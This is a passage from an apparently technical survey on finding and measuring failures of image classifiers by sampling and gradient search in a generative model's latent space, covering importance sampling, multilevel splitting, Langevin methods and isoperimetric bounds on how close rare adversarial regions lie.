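Dimension affects blind sampling through the number of separate parts an adversarial set can have. Suppose each parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, and the model fails when every parameter is at least a distance c from zero. A failure probability p of 10% requires c = 0.25 for eight parameters and c = 0.023 for 100. Since no parameter of a failing point can be within c of zero, the adversarial set splits into 2ⁿ separate parts, one for each combination of signs of the n parameters. In either case, 20,000 draws produce about 2,000 failures. With eight parameters, that is about eight failures in each of the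 256 parts. With 100 parameters, there are about 10³⁰ parts, and the failures will almost certainly all lie in different ones. Finding a failure takes ten draws on average in both cases, but with 100 parameters the sample misses practically all of the parts.

Even so, a suitable model could describe this set with the single number c. The number of samples a density estimate needs therefore depends on the method's assumptions about the set's shape.

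High dimension most affects methods that make few assumptions. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every sample and adds the bumps up. For a smooth density and a well-chosen bump width, its mean squared error with N samples in n dimensions falls in proportion to N^(−4/(4+n)), and no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. Halving the error takes 2^(1+n/4) times as many samples, which is 8 times as many in eight dimensions and about 67 million times as many in 100. All of these samples have to be failures, and a blind draw is a failure with probability p, so blind sampling needs an average of 1/p draws for each one.

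A single Gaussian assumes much more, but its covariance matrix still has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 36 for n = 8 and 131,328 for n = 512. Kruse and colleagues warn that these matrices become unreliable or unusable when there are more dimensions than samples. A hundred failures in 512 dimensions vary in at most 99 directions around their mean. A Gaussian fitted to them has no spread in the remaining 413 directions, so its samples never differ from the mean in those directions.

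Kruse and colleagues get around this with a low-rank mixture of Gaussians, each of which varies freely in only a few learned directions and has equal noise in the rest. In 200 dimensions, eight such directions take 1,600 numbers, compared with 20,100 for a full covariance matrix. On all five test problems, which had between 40 and 202 dimensions, a low-rank mixture gave the most accurate failure probability, ahead of the mixtures with full matrices. So a few hundred dimensions don't rule out learning where failures lie, provided the failures have a simple enough structure that the method can exploit.

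It is harder to know whether the learning has succeeded. Monteiro and colleagues estimate the density of failures from a fixed sample to work out how much each input contributes to them. Their method works with any density estimator, including Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows, but they say its main limitation is that there is no general theoretical guarantee on the quality of the estimate.

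### When only a few directions matter

A function of many inputs may be much more sensitive to some of them than to others. Bergstra and Bengio say that such a function has a low effective dimension. Their simplest example is a function of two inputs that hardly depends on the second. A grid of nine points tests only three values of the first input, three times each, whereas nine random points test nine different values.

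They found this pattern in real neural networks. When they varied seven hyper-parameters, only one to four made much difference, depending on the data set. Eight random trials did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. The data sets on which only one or two hyper-parameters mattered were also the easiest, and two random trials were often enough to do reasonably well on them.

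Image classifiers may well behave similarly. Three of the eight parameters in the object-detection experiment set the object's colour, and Hamdi and colleagues report that colour played no significant role in fooling the detector, so the search was closer to five-dimensional than to eight-dimensional. It is less clear whether the same is true of a GAN's latent vector. The directions that matter need not line up with the coordinates, and they may differ between classes, just as different hyper-parameters mattered for different data sets.

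If the score depends on only k directions, so does p, and adding irrelevant coordinates doesn't change p. Learning also becomes easier, because a method that can identify those directions only has to estimate a density in k dimensions. With k = 5, halving the error of a kernel estimate takes about five times as many samples, however large n is.

Failures can still be rare when the effective dimension is low. The toy problem has an effective dimension of one, the lowest possible, but blind sampling still takes 3.5 million draws per failure. Bergstra and Bengio found a milder form of this problem with a larger model that had up to 32 hyper-parameters. In 128 trials, random search found a better model than a researcher's mix of manual and grid search on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. They concluded that the best settings occupied small regions, which random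 trials don't reliably find.

A tester who takes random steps of fixed length doesn't benefit from the fact that only one direction matters for crossing a flat boundary. In 512 dimensions, the chance of success is 4×10⁻³⁴, because nearly all of a random step's length lies in the other 511 directions. To benefit, the tester would have to know the important direction beforehand, and blind sampling doesn't use earlier results that might reveal it.

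Whether sampling scales poorly with dimension depends on how the samples are drawn and what they are used for. Blind sampling from the prior takes about 1/p queries to find a failure and 100/p to measure p to within 10%, whatever the dimension. These numbers grow with n only where p falls with n, for instance because a failure requires many parameters to be in a narrow range at once. Reaching a flat boundary with random steps of fixed length takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, even if only one direction matters. Learning the full distribution of failures without assumptions about its shape takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of directions that matter, even where failures are common. Hamdi and Ghanem were criticising a method that learns distributions, so this last result is the one that supports their claim. Their figure of 180⁸ pictures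 does not establish it, because that is the number needed for a complete grid.

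## Sampling that is steered towards failures

In the toy problem, pictures at w·z = 3 and w·z = −3 both pass, but the one at 3 scores lower and lies closer to the failures. Blind sampling makes no use of this. Steered sampling moves later draws towards places where earlier ones scored low, or where the gradient shows the score falling. The draws then no longer follow the prior, so the share that fail does not equal the failure probability p, but the tester can correct for this.

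### Importance sampling

Let π(z) be the density of the prior and q(z) the density that the tester actually samples from, known as the proposal. Importance sampling weights each failure by the ratio of the two densities:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_A(z_i) · π(z_i)/q(z_i),

where the N points z_i come from q, and 1_A(z) is 1 if the model fails at z and 0 otherwise. If q makes a failure ten times as likely as the prior does, that failure counts for a tenth. The estimate is right on average because integrating (π/q)·q over the adversarial set A gives the integral of π over A, which is p. This holds only if q is above zero at every possible failure.

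The ideal proposal is the prior restricted to A and rescaled. Every draw from it would be a failure with weight exactly p, so one draw would be enough to determine p. But writing this density down requires knowing both p and A, so practical methods approximate it.

In the toy problem, a good approximation is the prior moved to the boundary, a Gaussian of unit variance centred on 5w. Half of its draws fail, and each failure has weight exp(12.5 − 5w·z). The relative error of N draws is √(5.7/N), so about 570 draws are enough to estimate p to within 10%, compared with 350 million blind draws. The number of dimensions doesn't matter, because the 511 directions perpendicular to w have the same distribution under π and q, so they cancel out of the weight.

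They cancel only if the proposal matches them exactly. If its standard deviation s in each of those directions is 1.1 instead of 1, each direction multiplies the mean squared weight by s²/√(2s² − 1), or 1.0154. Seven such directions raise it by 11%, but 511 raise it about 2,500-fold, and the estimate then takes 1.65 million draws instead of 570. This is called weight degeneracy, where a few draws carry nearly all the weight.

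A proposal can therefore produce many failures and still give a poor estimate of p. About the Gaussian built earlier from a hundred known failures, 57% of its draws are failures, but its centre is slightly off in 511 directions. These small errors multiply the mean squared weight by about 165, so measuring p to within 10% takes about 110,000 draws.

### Learning the proposal

A tester who doesn't know w has to learn the proposal from queries. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

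1. Draw points from the current proposal, starting with the prior, and query them.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a chosen share of the points, such as the lowest-scoring fifth, meet.
3. Fit a new proposal to those points, weighting each by π/q.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate p from the last proposal's draws.

The fit in step 3 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the ideal proposal and the fitted one. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts from an improved version of the method that has no sharp cut-off. This version gives every point a weight that rises smoothly as the point nears failure, so every query contributes to the fit. The rise becomes steeper from round to round.

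Kruse and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with their low-rank mixtures and with mixtures of full-covariance Gaussians. They tested it on the Branches function, a nonlinear oscillator under random shaking, and the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16 with drifting sensors. Failures had probabilities between 0.06% and 0.1%. The table gives the mean error in p and its spread over 50 runs, along with the error blind sampling would have for the same number of queries.

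| Problem | n | Queries | Low-rank mixture | Full-covariance mixture | Blind sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 40 | 30,000 | −2.4% ± 1.8% | −99.7% | ±19% |
| Branches | 60 | 30,000 | +0.1% ± 2.7% | −99.9% | ±19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | 30,000 | −1.2% ± 2.4% | −99.9% | ±19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | 30,000 | +0.4% ± 3.1% | −99.9% | ±19% |
| F-16 | 202 | 69,000 | −49% ± 62% | −99.9% | ±15% |

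On the first four problems, the low-rank mixtures were far more accurate than blind sampling. The full-covariance mixtures used somewhat more queries than the low-rank ones and missed nearly all of the failure probability. On the F-16, even the low-rank mixture did worse than blind sampling would have. Steering towards failures can therefore be worse than not steering, and here a simple comparison with the error of blind sampling would have shown this.

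*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) adapts several Gaussians at once. Each Gaussian contributes its own best points to the next threshold, so no single Gaussian can dominate the search. To compute a point's weight, the method divides by the average density of all the Gaussians rather than the density of the one that produced the point. To keep the covariance matrices usable in high dimension, it blends each new estimate with the previous one and adds a small isotropic term.

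In one test, Helal and Elvira put the boundary of the toy problem at 3.5 instead of 5, so that p is 2.33×10⁻⁴ in any dimension. In 80 dimensions their method gave 2.13×10⁻⁴, which is 9% too low, with a spread of 6.5% between runs. A rival method that also adapts several proposals gave about twice the true value, and an older method with a single proposal gave 5.56×10⁻¹², about 40 million times too small. Helal and Elvira drew 15,000 points per round for seven to nine rounds. Blind sampling with the same number of points would have an error of 18% to 20%, so their method is more accurate, but the gain is modest at this failure probability. Its error also grows with dimension, while the error of blind sampling doesn't.

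### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, avoids importance weights. It places a series of easier targets between the prior and the failures and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_T | F_{T−1}),

where each event F_t contains the next and F_T is failure itself. In the toy problem, one draw in ten has w·z of at least 1.28. Of those, one in ten reaches 2.33, and the following levels are 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of the points beyond 4.75, 29% reach 5. The product of six factors of 0.1 and one of 0.29 is 2.9×10⁻⁷. The tester needn't know w or these levels in advance, because each level is simply the score that the lowest tenth of the current points reach.

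After each level, only a tenth of the points remain, and the tester has to refill the population without going back to the prior. One common way is to copy the survivors and move each copy to

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + βξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior and β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. If z′ still meets the current level, the copy moves there, and otherwise it stays where it was. Shrinking z slightly before adding noise keeps the points distributed like the prior, including their typical length. In the toy problem, whether a move succeeds depends only on w·z, so the other 511 directions don't lower the success rate. With β = 0.3, about half of the moves at the 4.26 level succeed.

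If the points at each level were independent, the squared relative errors of the seven factors would add up to about 56.5/N for N points per level. A relative error of 10% would then require 5,650 points per level, or about 40,000 queries in all. The points are not independent, because copies resemble their originals, so the actual number of queries is higher, possibly several times higher, but still far below 350 million. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, and the total number of queries grows roughly with the square of that logarithm instead of with 1/p.

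Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) applied splitting to neural-network classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They drew random pixel perturbations of a given image and estimated the share that violates a property, such as keeping the correct label. Any violation found is a real counterexample, but finding none is only statistical evidence that violations are rare. The same procedure works in a latent space, since it needs only a prior to sample from and a score to rank points by.

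However, splitting only helps if the score falls as samples approach a failure. If a classifier is fully confident everywhere outside a small patch of failures, all passing points have the same score, and splitting does no better than blind sampling. Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic traps come close to this case. A tester who sees only labels, not confidences, has this problem with every classifier.

### Langevin sampling

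With white-box access, the tester can use the gradient as well. To make failures more common without leaving the prior behind altogether, take as the target

q(z) ∝ π(z) · exp(−λf(z)),

which multiplies the prior by a factor that is larger where the score is lower. Multiplying a density by such a factor is known as exponential tilting, and λ sets its strength. Langevin sampling draws from q by repeating the step

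z′ = z + τ∇log q(z) + √(2τ) · ξ,

where τ is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian prior, ∇log q(z) = −z − λ∇f(z), so each step combines a pull towards the origin, a push towards lower scores and a random kick. Without the kick this would be plain gradient descent, which ends at a single point. With it, the points spread over the whole of q. Finite steps distort the result slightly, and many versions correct for this by rejecting some of the steps according to a fixed rule.

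Suppose the tester in the toy problem tilts the prior by exp(λw·z), with w·z in place of −f. The target is then exactly the prior shifted by λw, and λ = 5 gives the 570-draw proposal described above. The tester doesn't need to know w, since the gradient supplies it at every step.

Simulators often provide no gradient. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses a fast differentiable model to steer the sampling and queries the slow simulator only at the selected points. The tilt is exp(−ℓ tanh h(z)), where h is the fast model's margin, negative for a predicted failure, and ℓ is the strength. On a function of 1,000 variables, estimating p with the fast model alone gave an error of about 64%, and the combined method reduced this to around 20%. It clearly beat blind sampling only up to about 300 slow queries. Beyond that, a bias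 of 2% became noticeable, which Cheng and Doostan attribute to imperfect Langevin sampling. On a heat-flow problem with 400 inputs and fewer than 100 slow queries, the method lowered the relative error from 85% to 65%. Each case typically required about a million runs of the fast model.

These experiments concern failure probabilities of 1% to 5%. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the tilt can favour one point over another by a factor of at most e^(2ℓ), or about 112 for the ℓ = 2.36 used on the 1,000-variable function. That is more than enough when one draw in fifty fails, but making half of the draws fail in the toy problem would require a factor of about 3.5 million, and so an ℓ of at least 7.5.

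Other samplers move a group of points together. *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses them to train models on difficult examples rather than to measure p. The samples start from a training example and move towards higher loss, with a penalty that grows with distance from the start. In one version, points in promising areas multiply and others disappear, which lets the group leave a local optimum that would trap a single point. In another, Stein variational gradient descent, the points follow a shared gradient and push one another apart, with no random noise. Xu and Zhu warn that guarantees for ordinary Langevin sampling rely on the log-Sobolev constant, which is problematic in high dimensions.

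### When sampling beats optimisation

*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the idea that sampling suffers in high dimension. The paper compares sampling with minimisation on functions U whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. U must curve upwards in every direction outside a ball of radius R, but it may have many valleys inside the ball. To sample from the density proportional to e^(−U) within a fixed accuracy, Langevin sampling needs a number of steps that grows roughly linearly with the dimension n, as long as L, R and the other constants stay fixed. On some of these functions, every minimisation method that uses only values and derivatives needs on the order of (LR²/ε)^(n/2) steps to come within ε of the lowest value.

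Sampling can be easier than optimisation here because it doesn't require finding the minimum. A deep but very narrow valley may contain the minimum and still hold almost none of the probability. An optimiser has to find that valley among exponentially many possible places, while a sampler can miss it and still be accurate. If the permitted error is 1% of the total probability, the sampler can leave out any region that holds less than that.

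A narrow valley may be exactly what someone searching for failures needs to find. The theorem helps only after tilting has given the failures a substantial share of the target density. It also does not support blind sampling, because every Langevin step uses a gradient. The bound for sampling includes a factor that grows exponentially with LR². If the valleys extend as far out as a typical draw from a 512-dimensional Gaussian, R² is about 512, and the bound is exponential in the dimension. The result shows that gradient-guided sampling can scale well on some functions, but a classifier's score in a latent space is not guaranteed to be one of them.

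### Tilting a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model generates images step by step, tilting fits in naturally. At each step the network estimates the gradient of the log density of the noisy image x_t. Let x₀ be the clean image that will come out at the end. To draw from the image distribution multiplied by exp(−λC_y(x₀)), the tester has to add the gradient of

log E[exp(−λC_y(x₀)) | x_t]

at every step. This expectation runs over all clean images that x_t could still become, and it has no simple formula. A common shortcut is to run the classifier on the network's current best guess at x₀. The resulting images only approximate the tilted distribution, and without their density the tester can't compute the weights for an unbiased estimate of p. Tilting is therefore more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. If λ is too large, the pictures may also stop looking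 like the intended class, so that they no longer count as errors of the classifier.

Tilting needs gradients but doesn't require examples of known failures. The alternative is to train a diffusion model on failures, as *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* does. Kruse and colleagues describe earlier work by Delecki and colleagues that trains such a model in rounds, much like the cross-entropy method. They say that this model and other neural-network proposals work well in high dimensions but require a lot of computation.

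### Failures that the sampler never finds

Adding a second set of failures to the toy problem, at w·z ≤ −5, doubles p, but a tester who samples around 5w will report half of the true value. The chance that any one draw lands in the second set is about 8×10⁻²⁴, so the weights look normal, repeated runs agree with one another, and the results show no sign of the missing half.

Gao and Karniadakis observed this in a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, where a parameter c controls how rare the failures are. They ran the improved cross-entropy method 50 times for each value of c, with a mixture of three components and 1,000 draws per round, and compared it with their own version.

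| c | Standard: error | Standard: spread between runs | New version: error | New version: spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 61% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% | 8.4% | 15% |

As failures become rarer, the standard method's error rises, even though its estimates vary less between runs. At c = 4.5 the runs agree to within about 7%, but their average is wrong by 24%. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to samples that miss the third region, and the small spread suggests that this happens in nearly all runs. Doubling the number of components to six raised the error to 31%.

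Other experiments show the same problem. On a system with four failure regions, Helal and Elvira found that the rival method's four Gaussians settled on only two. Their own method found all four, but with fewer than four Gaussians it too settled on the most probable points. A tester rarely knows how many regions to expect. The F-16 could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling, and the full-covariance mixtures produced only stalls. They still scored higher than the low-rank mixtures on a standard measure of how well samples cover the real failures.

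To fix this, Gao and Karniadakis draw all first-round samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches much farther from the origin than a Gaussian, and reduce its share as the method gets closer to failure. They also start the mixture with 20 components and drop those it doesn't need. On a two-dimensional test with two opposite boundaries at distance 6.5, where p is about 8×10⁻¹¹, the error was 0.01% with a spread of 5.5% after about four rounds of 1,000 draws. Blind sampling would need over a trillion draws for an accuracy of 10%.

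The heavy tail helps much less in high dimension, where almost all draws from the prior lie in a thin shell around the origin, and so do most failures. Samples much farther out waste queries, so Gao and Karniadakis make the tail lighter as the dimension n grows, until it offers little advantage. They tested the effect of dimension only up to n = 20. In 512 dimensions, a missed region is more likely to lie in another direction on the same shell than farther out. A tester can reserve some queries for unsteered draws from the prior as a safeguard, but these will seldom hit a rare region.

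## Why a rare adversarial region can be close

In the toy problem, only one draw in 3.5 million is a failure, yet half of all draws lie within a distance of 5 of a failure. Two independent draws are typically 32 apart, so a new random draw usually lands much farther from the previous one than the nearest failure does. Something similar holds for adversarial sets of any shape under a Gaussian prior, and this is the main reason to search in a chosen direction instead of drawing at random.

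### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let A_η be the set of all points within distance η of the adversarial set A. Let d = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), which is how far from the origin a flat boundary must lie for the region beyond it to have probability p. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell proved independently in 1975, is

P(z ∈ A_η) ≥ Φ(η − d).

When η = d, the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. So if the model fails on a share p of draws, at least half of all draws lie within Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failure. Adding 2.33 to that distance covers at least 99% of draws. For a given p, neither distance depends on the dimension n.

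| p | Half of all draws lie within | 99% of draws lie within | First distance as a share of 22.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 4.65 | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 5.42 | 14% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 6.05 | 16% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 6.59 | 19% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 7.08 | 21% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20 | 7.53 | 23% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.61 | 7.94 | 25% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 8.32 | 27% |

The last column compares the distance with the typical length of a latent vector in 512 dimensions. If failures become ten million times rarer, blind sampling needs about ten million times as many samples to find one, but the distance increases only from 2.33 to 6.

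The toy problem is the worst case. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) states the theorem that, among all sets with the same probability, a set with a flat boundary has the fewest points near it. Any other shape is at least as close to a typical draw. For example, a ball around the origin with the toy problem's failure probability has a radius of about 19.2 in 512 dimensions, so a typical draw is about 3.4 away from it.

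The distance doesn't depend on the dimension n, but typical draws get longer as n grows, so the same distance becomes relatively short. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with noisy copies of an image. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, which is closer than the error. With the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, a typical copy is 5.54 away, and the error is more than twenty times closer. Likewise, a failure at distance 5 is close in a 512-dimensional latent space but remote in an eight-dimensional one, where a typical draw has length 2.8.

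### A bound for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, apply the inequality to image generators. They assume that z has a standard Gaussian prior and that the generator is smooth, meaning that a short move in latent space can change the picture only by a limited amount:

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖),

where ω is an increasing function. They assume nothing about the classifier. If no class takes up more than half of the latent space, the share of pictures that a change of size η or less can move to another label, while staying among the generator's outputs, is at least

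1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

The proof takes each class in turn, treats all the other classes together as the set A, and adds up the points that lie near A. When distance is measured in latent space, ω⁻¹(η) is η, and the result doesn't require a smooth generator. For η = 2, at least 83% of latent vectors lie within a distance of 2 of one with a different label. With ten equally common classes, the sharper version of the theorem implies that half of all latent vectors lie within 0.36 of one with a different label.

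Smoothness matters only for converting this to image distance. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, a latent move of length 5 changes the picture by at most 5L. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors. In 512 dimensions, the change is then at most 22% of a typical picture's length if L = 1. If L is above about 4.5, the limit exceeds the typical length. A failure that is close in latent space can therefore look quite different from the starting picture.

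Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with measurements on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using GANs with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the points, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or picture. The ranges cover the three classifiers tested on each data set.

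| Data set | Where distance is measured | Theoretical limit | Nearest label change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Latent space | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| SVHN | Generated pictures | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent space | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated pictures | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |

The latent limit is within a factor of about six of the measurements. The pixel-space limit is much looser, probably because ω is the largest change a move could cause, and most moves cause less. Training one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist pixel perturbations made its nearest pixel-space failures ten times more distant than those of the same network with ordinary training, but increased the latent distance by only a fifth.

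The theorem also covers pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of generated pictures and no class is too large, at least 81% of latent vectors have a point within distance 2 where both classifiers change their label. A failure of one model may therefore also be a failure of another model that the tester cannot inspect.

Adversarial sets made of many pieces are even closer. Fawzi and colleagues consider a latent space divided like a checkerboard into unit cubes of two classes. Their formula implies that in 512 dimensions, at least 99.4% of points are within 0.01 of the other class.

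### How far the premises hold

Fawzi and colleagues count every change of label, even when the new label is correct, so their bound also holds for a perfect classifier and for a person sorting the pictures. They conclude that if small changes never fool people, a smooth generator with a very large latent space cannot describe natural images. The first table above is more useful to a tester because its p includes only failures.

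*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) makes the same correction by defining errors against the true label and using a separate generator for each class. It finds a large gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and the best existing classifiers, and concludes that the claimed inevitability of adversarial examples does not apply to real image distributions. The gap means that better classifiers are possible, but it doesn't make an existing classifier's failures any more distant.

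The inequality requires some failures to exist, since d is infinite when p is zero. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that much of this theory depends on a non-zero error rate. The paper generalises a different result, which links the lowest achievable error under attack to the effort needed to turn one class's distribution into another's. That result holds even for a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary pictures.

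A tester can search a generator's latent space even if its images don't exactly match real ones, but drawing conclusions about photographs requires that match. Fawzi and colleagues show that a slightly inaccurate generator loosens their bound only slightly. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses real data, without a generator, to estimate how many images lie near a set of a given size.

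Not every search space has a Gaussian prior. StyleGAN's z has one, but its style vectors don't, and scene parameters are often uniform. For a cube with sides of length 1, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* applies Φ to each Gaussian coordinate to make it uniform. This shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 of its original size, so half of the points in the cube lie within 0.4 · Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failure. For p = 1% that is 0.93. Random points in a 512-dimensional cube are about 9.2 apart, so 0.93 is close. In eight dimensions they are only about 1.1 apart, so the theorem is of little help with Hamdi and colleagues' renderers and simulators.

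*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the analysis of the cube to attacks that target one particular wrong label. A single label may occupy only a small part of the space, so the proof allows a larger radius. The distances in the table likewise grow as p shrinks.

### A near failure still has to be found

The theorem shows that a failure is near but not in which direction. If the score stays flat right up to the boundary, it can't be used to find the direction, however close the failure is.

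Some theorems do come with an algorithm. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that when the coordinates are independent, attacks whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can nearly match the guarantee from concentration of measure. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such attacks to classifiers with very low error rates. These attacks change about √n coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 23 out of 512. But both results measure distance by how many coordinates change, not how far they move, so they don't guarantee a way to find the short moves in the table.

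For ordinary classifiers, the evidence is mostly experimental. Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used 200 gradient steps to search for the error nearest each copy. For all five models they tested, the median distance was close to the theoretical limit. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph, typically 31.4 away from it, were misclassified as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and the gradient search found one at 0.189. These experiments were in pixel space, but they show that gradient search can find the failures that the theorem guarantees exist, at least on real networks with graded scores.

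### Moves that change the right answer

A move of length 5 in latent space may turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8. If the classifier then outputs "8", it is correct. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the model's label but not the true score, which determines the correct label.

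Their latent-variable model is simple enough to solve exactly. The correct label depends on v·z, for a fixed vector v. The classifier doesn't see z but only the features x = Fz + u, where F is a matrix and u is noise, and it decides by the sign of θ·x. An attacker moves z by at most ε. To leave the true score unchanged, the move must be perpendicular to v. For ordinary Euclidean distance, a consistent attack exists if and only if

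ε · ‖P Fᵀθ‖ ≥ |θ · (Fz + u)|.

The right-hand side measures how decisively the classifier assigned its current label. On the left, Fᵀθ is the latent-space direction the classifier responds to, and P removes its component along v. Without the consistency requirement, P drops out and the attack becomes easier. If Fᵀθ points exactly along v, the left side is zero and no consistent attack exists, however large ε is.

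Let c be the cosine of the angle between v and the direction the classifier responds to. The shortest consistent move is then 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the shortest move that changes the label. Suppose the same relation holds in the toy problem, with w as the classifier's direction. From a point where w·z = 0, the nearest failure is 5 away if w is perpendicular to v. The shortest consistent move is 5.8 for c = 0.5 and 35 for c = 0.99. A move of 35 is longer than a typical latent vector, and it would end in a part of the latent space that is almost never sampled from the prior. So the better a classifier tracks the true class, the more of its nearby label changes are correct.

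In the setting that Vilucchio and colleagues analyse most closely, even the best possible estimate from limited data is slightly off, so perfect alignment is impossible and consistent attacks never disappear entirely. Their definition of a consistent attack is also stricter than necessary. It counts only moves that leave the true score exactly unchanged, which underestimates how many attacks preserve the label, since a 3 can become a slightly odder 3 without becoming an 8. The larger limitation is that nobody knows v for real pictures, and the true class is unlikely to depend on a single direction, so human checks like those Song and colleagues carried out are still necessary.

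### Two hundred seeds

A detector of AI-generated pictures avoids the problem of changing labels, because every picture from the generator is AI-generated however far z moves. Zhou and colleagues separately tested such a detector with a single prompt, "a photo of a cat". They took up to 50 gradient steps from each of 200 random seeds, and 164 seeds led to pictures that passed as real. In a related comparison, the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 28.05 before optimisation and 28.18 after, so the pictures still fitted their prompts.

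The starting noise has 16,384 coordinates and a typical length of 128. Even if only one random draw in a billion fooled the detector, half of all draws would lie within a distance of 6 from a failure, which is less than 5% of that length. The high success rate fits this prediction. The 36 unsuccessful seeds are also consistent with it, since 50 steps may have been too few.

Zhou and colleagues plotted the successful latents and the starting points with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay together. The two groups were thoroughly mixed. The researchers infer that the successful latents are small deviations from their starting points and don't lie in a distinct region.

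The plot is weak evidence for either conclusion. Independent draws in this space are about 181 apart. If the optimisation had moved every seed by 50 in the same direction, each result would still be far closer to its own starting point than to any other, and its distance from the other starting points would grow by only about 4%. t-SNE would probably show the same mixture even if all 164 successes lay beyond a single flat boundary, as in the toy problem.

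The step size is better evidence that the moves were short. Each step of the published procedure moves z by 0.001 times the length of the gradient, so covering a distance of 5 in 50 steps would require an average gradient length of 100. Averaging the 164 displacements would test the other conclusion. The average would be as long as a typical displacement if they all pointed the same way, but only about 8% as long if their directions were unrelated.

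## Following the gradient through the generator

A typical latent vector in the toy problem is about 5 away from the nearest failure, but a step of that length in a random direction almost certainly goes the wrong way. A tester with white-box access can compute the right direction at every point with about as much computation as a few queries, however many dimensions the latent space has.

### The latent gradient

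The score f(z) = C_y(G(z)) applies one function after another, so the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇f(z) = J_G(z)ᵀ · ∇C_y(x), with x = G(z).

The last factor is the classifier's image gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the confidence changes with one pixel value. The generator's Jacobian, J_G(z), has a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent coordinate. Column i shows how the picture changes when z_i increases slightly. To get entry i of the latent gradient, we multiply each entry in column i by the matching entry of the image gradient and add up the products.

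The multiplication also removes any part of the image gradient that is perpendicular to every change the generator can make through a small latent move. In a 512-dimensional latent space, such moves can change a picture of 150,528 values in at most 512 independent ways. The removed part includes most of the fine pixel noise that ordinary adversarial attacks exploit.

This Jacobian has about 77 million entries, but the tester never has to construct it in full. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, starts from the score and multiplies a vector by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn. One backward pass yields all n entries of the latent gradient and takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass that produced the score. Without backpropagation, the tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one coordinate at a time. This takes n + 1 queries,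 or 513 for a latent vector of 512 coordinates and 16,385 for the starting noise of Stable Diffusion.

### Projected gradient descent

Gradient descent moves z a short distance against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If nothing holds z back, it may drift to vectors that the prior almost never produces, where the generator has had no training. Projected gradient descent therefore returns z to an allowed region after each step:

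z′ = Π(z − α∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖).

Here α is the length of a step, and Π maps any point outside the region to the nearest point inside. For a ball of radius ρ around the starting vector z₀,

Π(z) = z₀ + (z − z₀) · min(1, ρ/‖z − z₀‖).

Another choice is the thin shell in which nearly all Gaussian draws lie. The projection then rescales z to length √n.

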